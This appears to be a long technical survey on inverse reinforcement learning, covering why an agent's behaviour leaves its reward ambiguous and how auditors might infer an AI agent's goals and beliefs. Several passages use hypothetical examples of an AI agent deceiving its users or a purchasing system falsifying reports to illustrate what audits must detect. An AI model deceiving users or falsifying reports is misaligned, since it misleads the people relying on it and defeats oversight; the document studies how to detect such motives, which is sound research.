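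The ambiguity is more serious for an auditor, who wants to understand an agent's motives, than for someone who only wants to imitate the agent. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that inferred preferences used for imitation need not match the demonstrator's intentions as long as they help, but those used to understand motives must match as closely as possible.

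A detector that takes a reward function as input can give different verdicts on reward functions that produce the same behaviour. All of these reward functions support the claim that the agent tends to end up in B, but only some support the claim that it values being in B rather than getting there. An observer can check the detector by shaping the inferred reward with various potentials and running the detector again. If the verdict changes, it depends on something that the agent's behaviour does not determine.

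When several reward functions produce the same behaviour, a more elaborate surrogate fitted to that behaviour cannot be used to determine which one the agent has. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself. A detector can still favour the right reward, but only because of its prior.

### Conventions that select one reward

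To report a single reward, the observer has to fix $v$ by convention. Econometricians usually choose an anchor action and treat its reward as known in every state. Kang gives the example of Rust's study of bus engines, in which the anchor is replacing the engine and the model specifies the replacement cost in advance.

If the anchor action $a_0$ has a reward of zero, the reward formula becomes an equation for the values alone:

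$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a_0] - \lambda \log \pi(a_0 \mid s)$$

This has exactly one solution. In the two-state example, suppose the observer takes staying as the anchor. An agent that stays in A remains in A, so $V(A) = -\log(0.335)/(1-0.9) = 10.94$, and likewise $V(B) = 1.70$. The reward for moving from A to B is then $-0.41 + 10.94 - 0.9 \times 1.70 = 9$, which is the shaped reward. If the observer takes moving as the anchor, the same calculation gives the original reward. Both calculations use the same log, so the choice of anchor alone determines whether the agent appears to value being in B or arriving there.

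*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the idea from a single action to any weighted average of the rewards in each state. In the example, requiring the two rewards in each state to sum to zero gives another reward function, with 0.225 for moving to B, 0.725 for staying there, and −0.225 and −0.725 for the respective alternatives. Under this reward function, the agent appears to value both moving to B and staying there.

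Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which policies the model can explain. The anchor is evidence about the agent only when the observer has independent reason to believe it. An observer can find the price of a new engine on an invoice, but no such document records what the purchasing system gains by doing nothing.

### From a cloned policy to a reward

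The formula turns behavioural cloning into a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The observer first fits a clone $\hat\pi$, then computes $\lambda \log \hat\pi(a \mid s)$ and adds whichever $v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ the convention requires. With $v = 0$, the second step needs no knowledge of the environment. (Researchers apply a version of this to language models, where the log-probability of a token plays the part of the reward.)

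*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that fitting a clone by maximum likelihood is the same optimisation problem as running a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) over rewards of the form $\lambda \log p$, where $p$ ranges over the same class of policies as the clone. This holds even when the recorded behaviour is finite. IRL can therefore improve on cloning only by restricting the rewards it considers, for example to weighted sums of a few features. Such a restriction can be well founded, but it is an assumption about the agent that the observer adds to the data.

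Obtaining a reward function from an agent's behaviour is no evidence that the agent has an objective, because any policy that gives every action nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward. The calculation therefore returns a reward function even for an agent that turns left 73% of the time out of habit, or one that chooses at random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that when an agent does not follow the assumed model, the procedure still selects a well-defined reward, which need not be the agent's own.

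### Errors in rare actions

The logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.001 and the clone assigns it 0.01, its inferred reward rises by $\lambda \log 10$, or about $2.3\lambda$, with $v$ fixed. The same absolute error in an action with probability 0.5 changes the inferred reward by only about $0.02\lambda$.

Training does little to prevent such errors. In a state with two actions, overestimating the rarer one in this way raises the average log-loss by only about 0.007 per decision. There is also a 37% chance that the agent never takes the rarer action in 1,000 visits to the state. In that case, a clone that copies the observed frequencies would give the action a probability of zero, and the formula would give it a reward of minus infinity.

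Practical methods therefore clip their estimates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests clipping the estimated probabilities away from zero. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) fits $Q$ and $V$, computes $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ for each recorded step, clips and rescales the results, and trains a reward network to predict them. It fixes the free part of the values by assigning zero to absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. Clipping keeps the estimates stable, but the threshold determines how bad the rarest actions appear. A floor of 0.01 would produce the $2.3\lambda$ error above.

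Rare actions can be more informative about an agent's objectives than common ones. If an agent almost never deceives its users, an auditor may want to know whether its reward function penalises deception slightly or heavily enough to nearly forbid it. Deception probabilities of 0.01 and 0.000001 correspond to rewards that differ by $9.2\lambda$, but a log of a few thousand decisions would barely be enough to distinguish the second probability from zero.

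An anchor can enlarge the error further. Suppose that staying is the anchor and that the agent in A stays with probability 0.001, but the clone estimates 0.01. The estimate of $V(A)$ then falls by $2.3\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, which is $23\lambda$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, because the same error enters the equation for $V(A)$ at every future step. The inferred reward for moving to B falls by nearly the same amount. The anchor should therefore be an action that the agent takes often. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reports experiments in which its method, GenPQR, was more stable than DeepPQR, an earlier anchor-based method, when the anchor action was rare or there were many actions.

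### How quickly the errors shrink

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the two-step method with a convention that avoids this amplification. Among all rewards compatible with the policy, they select the one with the smallest mean square, weighting each state and action by how often the agent visits it. Geometrically this is a projection, which cannot lengthen an error. They bound the mean squared error of the estimated reward, up to a constant factor, by

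$$\lambda^2\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)\left[\Delta + \frac{C\,\tau}{N}\right]$$

$N$ is the number of recorded steps, and $\tau$ is roughly the number of steps after which the agent's position no longer depends on where it started. $C$ measures the complexity of the class of policies the observer picks the clone from, and also contains logarithms of $N$ and $1/\alpha$. $\Delta$ measures how far the best policy in that class is from the agent's, so a class that is too simple leaves an error that more data cannot remove. $\alpha$ is the smallest probability that policies in the class can give an action. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the first factor, but it can also increase $\Delta$, because the policies can no longer match how rarely the agent takes some actions.

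Belomestny and colleagues show that, for flexible neural-network clones, the squared error falls with the amount of data $N$ as $N^{-2b/(2b+d)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state and $b$ is the smoothness of the agent's $Q$ function (roughly, how many derivatives it has). No method can achieve a better exponent, even if the observer already knows the free function $v$. With $b = 2$, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data when the state has two dimensions, and a million times as much when it has 20.

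Strong assumptions about the reward make the problem much easier. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features and show that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. The divergence between the fitted policy's trajectories and the agent's also shrinks at this rate towards the minimum achievable with the available weights. Earlier guarantees for comparable measures of fit fell only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In deterministic environments where the reward has the assumed form, no method can improve on the $1/n$ rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

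Their measure of error gives more weight to reward changes that affect behaviour more, and none to changes that don't affect it. In mazes where every door is red and nothing else is, the "door" and "red" features are identical, and only the sum of their weights influences the agent. The theorem assumes that the features contain no such duplicates. If they do, the guarantee still applies to the sum, but the observer learns nothing about how the sum is split between the two features, and the detector needs that split.

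The guarantee of Belomestny and colleagues also concerns an average over what the agent usually does, so an error of $2.3\lambda$ in an action that accounts for one step in 1,000 adds only about $0.005\lambda^2$ to the mean squared error. The error is measured against the representative reward that the observer's convention selects, so a small error does not mean that the estimate is close to the reward on which the developers trained the agent.

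*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that pools data from many tasks. It fits the action scores of all the tasks' policies together, reconstructs a reward for each task, and selects from a list of candidates the policy with the highest estimated value in a target environment. Pooling can make the estimated policies more accurate. But when the target environment differs from the original, the choice can depend on a part of the reward that the original policy does not determine, as in the locked door example. Accurate policy estimates alone do not reveal that part.

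### States that the agent never visits

The results above concern rewards for things the agent does at least occasionally. Its behaviour does not constrain the reward in states it cannot reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this result to continuous states and actions, showing that a soft-optimal agent's trajectories determine its reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes on states and actions it has zero probability of visiting.

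A perfectly optimal agent's behaviour also reveals little about the rewards in places that it could reach but avoids. If the agent never enters a side room, the room may be empty, or it may contain a prize slightly smaller than the penalty for going in. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards inside can be almost anything, provided that the reward for stepping into the room is low enough to keep the agent out.

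A soft-optimal agent takes every action sometimes, so it would eventually visit every state it can reach and close these gaps, but this can take far too long. If entering a room requires ten consecutive actions that each have a probability of 0.01, the agent will enter on about one attempt in $10^{20}$. With no data from the room, the clone's probabilities for actions there reflect its inductive bias, and the formula converts them into rewards that look as precise as any others. If the month's log contains no occasion on which the purchasing system could have falsified a report, any reward for falsifying one fits the log.

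## When the agent's rationality or beliefs are unknown

The calculations above need a behavioural model, and they assume that the observer knows the right one. With a real agent, the observer has to guess. An agent that walks past a door may not want to go through it, but it may also plan badly or believe that the door is locked.

### One policy, several planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the behavioural model as a second unknown. They call it a planner, a rule $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and wants to infer $R$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner may return the same policy whatever reward it receives.

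Suppose an agent takes the shortest route to a door in every maze. At least four pairs of planner and reward fit:

| Planner | Reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises its total reward | 1 for reaching a door | It wants doors and is good at finding them |
| Minimises its total reward | −1 for reaching a door | It wants to avoid doors and always does the opposite |
| Indifferent: returns this policy for any reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing |
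| Greedy: maximises the reward for the next step only | 1 for the action it takes, 0 for all others | It wants to make exactly these moves |

The minimising pair exists for every agent. If $-p$ is the planner that treats each reward as its negative, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$ by definition, so $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$.

The ambiguity is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the shortfall from the best achievable total reward. Whatever policy a helper follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out.

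### Why simplicity does not select the true pair

Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in some reasonable programming language. A program that outputs a fitting pair can be made to output the policy by adding one short instruction that applies the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code also turn the policy into the indifferent pair or the greedy pair, so both are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The minimising pair needs only two more minus signs than the maximising one, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a reward from its negative.

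Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for people, the true pair is more complex than these degenerate ones because it also specifies which choices are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of such a person must specify how much of each price is due to bias, which cannot be determined from the prices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann support their conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, sometimes even with themselves.

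The conjecture is less convincing for artificial agents. A program that searches for the shortest path to a door has a short description that already consists of a planner and a reward, so the true pair may be as simple as the degenerate ones. Even then, choosing the simplest pair wouldn't single out the true one.

Other measures of simplicity also fail to exclude all the degenerate pairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves these pairs close to the minimum complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the indifferent and greedy pairs, but not a mixture that uses one pair in some states and the other in the rest.

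Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help either. It can narrow down the reward if the observer knows the agent is rational, but all four pairs in the table predict the same moves in every possible maze. Armstrong and Mindermann's result already covers multiple mazes, because they assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, and the state can include which maze the agent is in.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

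The observer needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The observer cannot get these from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must share many such assumptions.

Fairly modest assumptions can rule out these pairs for the maze agent. If we assume that the agent does better than chance at maximising its own reward, we can rule out the minimising and indifferent pairs. We can't rule out the greedy pair this way, because under that pair the agent maximises its reward perfectly. Ruling it out takes an assumption about the reward's structure, for instance that it depends on where the agent ends up and not on which action it takes.

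The developer of an artificial agent can test its competence at the training task, rather than assume it, by measuring how much training reward it earns. But training acts on behaviour, so it cannot select between the maximising pair and the minimising one, which behave alike. The choice between them makes little difference if the observer only wants to predict the agent. A network that scores doors positively and picks the highest score differs only by a sign from one that scores them negatively and picks the lowest. The sign matters once someone separates the reward from its planner, either to give it to a different planner or to report it as what the agent wants.

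It is riskier to assume that both the agent's competence and its goal carry over to new situations. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin could have been competent and trying to move right, or incompetent and trying to get the coin. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, which makes the first explanation more plausible, but only if skill at avoiding obstacles is a sign of skill at collecting coins.

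An observer could also learn the planner from other agents. Training many agents of the same design on known rewards produces pairs of reward and policy, from which a model can learn how a reward leads to a policy. Such pairs are easier to produce for artificial agents than for people, whose true rewards are unknown. The method still assumes that the unknown agent has the same planner as the trained agents, and that those agents pursue the rewards they were trained on. Skalse reports that Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

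Looking inside the agent can also resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls with a hand that only four tens can beat. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, from his confident play, that he has the tens. Her algorithm might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 50%. Reading her code would show which explanation is right, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest, but reading a clone's code would not, because the clone's training data contain only the call.

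### Which errors in the behavioural model matter

Even a sensible behavioural model will be slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, works out which errors an observer can make without inferring the wrong reward. Suppose the agent turns its reward into a policy by a rule $g$, while the observer assumes a rule $f$. The observer's model is robust to this error if $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$ always implies that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent. Equivalence can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies in the same order.

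Boltzmann rationality is a model of behaviour that resembles soft optimality, except that the agent evaluates each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on.

| Model the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong $\lambda$ |
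| Soft optimality | A wrong $\lambda$ and some other errors | A wrong $\lambda$ |

An agent with two actions might choose the better one 95% of the time, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the better action is worth about $2.9\lambda$ more in every state. The inferred reward correctly identifies the better action in each state, but not how much better it is. That may be enough to tell whether an agent seeks doors or red objects, but not to judge how strongly it objects to deceiving its users.

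None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor, however small the error, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. This is because potential shaping cancels over a run only if it uses the agent's own discount factor. Suppose the agent's is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.99. The observer then treats adding $0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward as harmless, and the convention that selects a single reward may include it. If it does, $0.09\,\Phi(s')$ is left over at every step under the agent's real discount factor. If $\Phi$ is −100 at doors, the inferred reward contains a spurious penalty of 9 for each arrival at a door, yet it fits the log perfectly under the observer's assumptions. Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem, because rewards with the same average under the observer's probabilities can have different averages under the agent's.

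These results only establish whether the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one, so a negligible difference counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error instead and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This can happen when the options differ little in value. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, an agent that values left 0.01 more than right goes left 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference goes left 49.75% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

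Their guarantees have to hold for every possible reward, so they describe the worst case, and typical errors may be smaller. Skalse cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

A developer knows the discount factor used in training and can often simulate the environment, whereas an outside auditor may have neither advantage. But the behavioural model must use the transition probabilities that the agent plans with. If the agent is mistaken about its environment, an observer who assumes the true probabilities has the wrong model.

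### An odd goal or a false belief

In the first section's maze, a door three moves away was worth 0.81 at the start and one ten moves away 0.39. Suppose a perfectly optimal agent has time to try only one door and heads for the farther one. It may value that door more than 2.1 times as much. Or it may value the doors equally but believe that the nearer one has less than a 48% chance of opening. Many combinations of values and beliefs also fit, because the choice depends only on each door's value multiplied by the believed chance that it opens.

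The explanations imply different behaviour once the agent learns something new. Seeing the nearer door open would redirect an agent with the false belief but not one that prefers the farther door. If the log contains no such event, we can't tell which explanation is correct.

### Predicting a choice after an intervention

Even an agent with a known goal and accurate beliefs about everything it has encountered can be unpredictable. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that aims to cure as many patients as possible and then meets patients on a new blood-pressure drug. Its current patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart in advance. Types 1 and 4 have blood pressure at level 1 and the others at level 0, but the drug fixes it at level 1 for everyone. The table shows which treatment, A or B, cures each type now, and which would cure each type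 on the drug under two internal models the AI might have.

| Patient type | Level now | Cured now by | With the drug, model X | With the drug, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |
| **Cured by A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Cured by B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything that has happened to current patients, and the AI currently prefers B under either model. With the new drug, it would still choose B if it had model X but would switch to A if it had model Y.

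Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. Suppose an intervention sets a variable $Z$ to the value $z$, and $Y = 1$ means a cure. In the simplest case, where the AI has no further information about the patient, the smallest advantage that decision $d$ could have over $d^*$ in the AI's internal model is

$$P_d(Z=z,\,Y=1) + P_{d^*}(Z=z,\,Y=0) - 1$$

The observer knows the outcomes only for patients already at $z$, and must allow for the possibility that $d$ fails and $d^*$ works for everyone else. If the result is above zero, the AI will not choose $d^*$. Otherwise, some internal model fits all the data and makes $d^*$ at least as good as $d$. The result is $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$ for B against A and $0.2 + 0 - 1 = -0.8$ for A against B, so the observer can rule out neither A nor B.

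At level 1, B cures all current patients and A cures half. The observer could then rule out A only if more than two thirds of current patients were already at level 1. If fewer than half were, no difference in cure rates would let the observer rule out A. Behaviour therefore supports predictions about conditions that were already common in the log, but is little help in predicting rare ones. Data from several environments can tighten the bounds. An observer who knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, cannot rule out any decision.

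Behaviour reveals even less about some of the AI's other beliefs. Under one definition, an AI is fair to a person if it believes that person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is consistent with the AI holding this belief, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair in this sense.

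The theorem assumes that the AI is right about the effects of its decisions in the original environment, that it maximises expected utility, and that the observer can see the utility it obtains. Bellot and colleagues relax each assumption. If the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1, the two results fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. If the AI pursues a proxy that is at least 90% likely to register success whenever the patient is cured, they are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the proxy to cures, both are −1, and the behaviour gives no information about the choice. The same is true for an auditor who has no idea what the AI is pursuing.

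### Estimating goals and beliefs together

Economists face the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that behaviour alone is not enough to determine an agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor all at once. In the 100-cell maze, the policy's 300 independent numbers were already too few to determine the 400 rewards, and the agent's beliefs about where each action leads could take another 39,600 numbers to describe.

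The usual remedy is to assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities, which the observer can estimate from the log. This makes the problem manageable by ruling out false beliefs. If the agent does hold a false belief, the observer will misattribute its effects to the reward. For example, an agent that avoids a door because it wrongly thinks it is locked will appear to dislike the door.

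When the reward is known, researchers can instead infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Given some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, their choices of serve direction show how they think each direction affects their chance of winning.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a similar example in which an agent chooses between two treatments and a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability $\alpha$ and observes where the agent switches treatments as $\alpha$ changes. Suppose the agent believes that one treatment cures a fraction $a$ of patients when the variable is 1, that the other cures a fraction $b$ when it is 0, and that neither works otherwise. An optimal agent switches where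 $\alpha a = (1-\alpha)b$, so a switch at $\alpha = 0.25$ shows that it believes $a$ is three times $b$. More generally, if an agent performs nearly optimally under a wide enough range of such interventions, its behaviour reveals an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility.

Tennis players presumably want to win, but treating an artificial agent's training reward as its known goal is risky. An observer who assumed that the CoinRun agent's goal was to reach the coin would have to explain why it runs past the coin, and might conclude that the agent believes the coin is at the end of the level.

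An agent's beliefs about other agents may also be unknown. In *MA-UITD* (2026), several agents act at the same time, and each tends to choose the actions that look best given what it expects the others to do. The observer can assume that the agents predict each other correctly or that they reason only a few steps about each other. The reward takes the same form under both assumptions, and only the beliefs attributed to the agents differ.

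The choice between such assumptions can still greatly change the estimated reward. Suppose a driver at a junction gains $g$ by going if the other car yields, loses $c$ if both go, and gets 0 by yielding. If the driver goes half the time, a soft-optimal model implies that going and yielding have the same expected reward. If the driver expects the other car to go half the time, then $c = g$. If the driver expects it to go 10% of the time, then $0.9g = 0.1c$, so $c = 9g$. The estimated loss from a collision is therefore nine times larger under the second belief, although the driver's behaviour is the same.

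### Judging actions against the agent's own map

An observer with access to an agent's internals can try to read its beliefs directly. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave the model the whole grid as text and prompted it to reach a goal square, using grids of up to 15 by 15 cells.

The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason about a move. They then trained a probe to predict, from these activations and a cell's coordinates, whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Running the probe on every cell produced a map. When the probe was a small neural network, it got about 70% of cells right, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe got only 39.1% on grids of that size. The neural network's maps usually placed the agent and the goal within about two steps of their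 true positions but often missed walls.

Next, Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

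The 57.9% is weaker evidence than it looks. When the goal is diagonally across an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal, so even a map with the goal in an arbitrary place would make many mistakes look correct. The agent's moves also matched the real grid more often (about 87%) than they matched the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced each blurry position to a single cell. Allowing several candidate positions raised the match with the decoded map above the match with the real grid, but it also let more moves count as optimal.

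It is also unclear whether the agent uses the decoded map. The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had read the map, did not change the agent's moves. Replacing them had an effect only when done in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. The probe may therefore have read information that was in the activations but had little effect on the decision.

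Some of the agent's errors would be hard to interpret even with a perfect map. In grids with a key but no door, the key was useless, yet the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The agent may have believed it would need the key, or it may have been drawn to keys for their own sake. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, which could explain either the belief or the attraction.

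## Observations that narrow the set of possible rewards

Observing a soft-optimal agent in one environment leaves the value $V(s)$ of every state undetermined. Observing it in a second environment narrows the possible values if the agent's reward stays the same. The formula $r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ must then give the same reward in both environments, although the policy, transitions and values may differ. This rules out most of the values that fit one environment alone.

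### Blocking the passage from A to B

In the two-state example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, suppose someone blocks the passage from A to B, as with the locked door earlier, so that an agent that chooses "move" in A stays there. The original reward then implies an even choice in A, while the shaped reward implies odds of $e^9$, or about 8,100 to 1, in favour of "move".

Both actions now lead to the same state, so the choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. Write $\tilde\pi$ for the policy in the blocked environment. Subtracting the formula for staying in A from the formula for moving gives

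$$r(A,\text{move}) - r(A,\text{stay}) = \lambda \log \frac{\tilde\pi(\text{move} \mid A)}{\tilde\pi(\text{stay} \mid A)}$$

With the passage open, the same subtraction gives

$$r(A,\text{move}) - r(A,\text{stay}) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(\text{move} \mid A)}{\pi(\text{stay} \mid A)} - \gamma\big(V(B) - V(A)\big)$$

The left-hand sides are equal, so the observer can solve for $V(B) - V(A)$. The log-odds of moving are 0.686 when the passage is open. If they are 0 when it is blocked, then $V(B) - V(A) = 0.686/0.9 = 0.762$. Substituting this into the formula gives the other rewards. For instance, the reward for staying in B exceeds the reward for staying in A by $\log(0.844/0.335) + 0.1 \times 0.762 = 1$.

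The table applies the calculation to three agents that behave identically while the passage is open. Rewards are relative to staying in A.

| Agent's reward | Log-odds of "move" in A when blocked | $V(B)-V(A)$ | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped | 9 | −9.24 | 9 | 0 | −10 |
| Log-policy | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.92 | −0.76 |

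In each case the observer recovers the agent's own reward up to a constant (and up to its scale, if $\lambda$ is unknown).

The observer can get this far without data from B in the blocked environment, but such data provide a check. Equating the two expressions for the reward for each of the four state-action pairs gives four equations with only three unknowns apart from the constant. If the remaining equation does not hold, no single reward explains both logs and at least one assumption is wrong.

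The check doesn't catch every error. An agent that hasn't noticed the block still chooses "move" in A 67% of the time and behaves as before in B. Its behaviour matches the log-policy row exactly, so an observer who assumes the agent knows about the block will conclude that it never looks ahead.

The calculation also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the state the action leads to, potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged for any arrangement of the doors, so an observer cannot tell by blocking passages whether the agent values being in B or arriving there.

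### How different the environments must be

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two soft-optimal agents with the same reward, or one agent observed twice. They call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')]$$

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. Here $w$ is a change to the values in one environment and $\tilde w$ a change to the values in the other. When the equation holds, both changes alter the reward in the same way, so the two logs together cannot rule them out. For a value-distinguishing pair, either no reward explains both policies or the reward is determined up to a constant. A 100-cell maze with four actions gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, so the condition holds if the actions have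 sufficiently varied effects.

Environments that differ only in the discount factor can also narrow the set of possible rewards, because potential shaping cancels only at the discount factor it was built for. In the two-state example with the passage open, an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ moves from A 59% of the time under the original reward and 99% of the time under the shaped one. This difference would reveal the shaping even if the reward depended on arriving in B. A developer can run this test more easily than an outside auditor, because the developer can train a second copy of the agent with another discount factor.

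Observing an agent in two different environments can still leave its reward ambiguous. Suppose a robot on a chequerboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step, so it alternates between black and white. Shaping with one potential for all black squares and another for all white ones changes the reward in the same way wherever the walls are. Observing the robot on any number of such boards therefore cannot reveal how the rewards on black squares compare with those on white ones.

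Environments that differ only slightly satisfy the condition in theory but require a great deal of data. If the passage from A fails 1% of the time instead of always, an agent with the original reward moves from A 66.5% of the time, and one with the shaped reward 67.0%. Their behaviour in B also differs by less than one percentage point, so telling the two agents apart with 95% accuracy would take more than 20,000 recorded steps. If the passage always fails, four choices in A are enough. Cao and colleagues describe this difference using the conditioning of the equations, which measures how much a small error in the estimated policies can distort the solution.

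An observer who only wants to predict the agent's behaviour in other environments may not need to identify the reward fully. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that observing environments with linearly independent transition matrices is enough for the inferred reward to transfer.

Some environments also reveal more about the reward than others. For rewards built from features, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that how much an environment reveals depends on how the features can differ between the trajectories available in it. In one pair of environments, unlimited feedback from the first yields a reward that works in both, but unlimited feedback from the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. Mazes in which every door is red leave the same kind of ambiguity, because feedback from them can't reveal whether a door's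 colour affects the reward.

### What a deadline reveals

One environment can be enough if the agent has a deadline and the observer knows it. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has a fixed number of steps and receives no reward afterwards. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, so with the original reward the agent stays and moves equally often in A and stays in B 73% of the time. The observer can use these frequencies to work out the difference between the rewards for staying and moving in each state. With two steps left, the agent moves from A 64% of the time. From the change between 64% and 50%, the observer can work out how much more the last step is worth in B than in A, which fixes the rewards in one state relative to those in the other.

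In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) work out when this succeeds for soft-optimal agents in deterministic environments. When the agent can get from any situation to any other and its deadline is distant enough, its behaviour determines its reward up to a constant if and only if no number greater than 1 divides the length of every possible loop. The robot on the chequerboard fails this test because all its loops have even length. The agent would pass if it could stand still in even one place, since standing still is a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay where it is.

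Random transitions between states can remove this guarantee. In an extreme example from the same paper, the next state is random whatever the agent does, so an agent that values one particular state behaves just like an agent that is indifferent to all of them.

Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, give a test that also works when actions have random outcomes. They write the reward formula for every state, action and time step that the agent can reach as one system of linear equations, then compute which changes to the reward leave all the equations satisfied. The reward is identifiable if adding a constant is the only such change. On a 5-by-5 grid where moves succeeded 90% of the time and the agent had 15 steps, the reward was identifiable, but not once the agent could no longer stay in the same cell. The reward was also not identifiable when the agent started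 in a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter, because the rewards inside the strip could then be almost anything.

### Assumptions about the form of the reward

Assumptions about the reward can replace some of the missing observations. A common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition under which this fixes the reward up to a constant: every non-constant potential must turn a state-only reward into one that also depends on the action. Whether this condition holds depends on the transitions.

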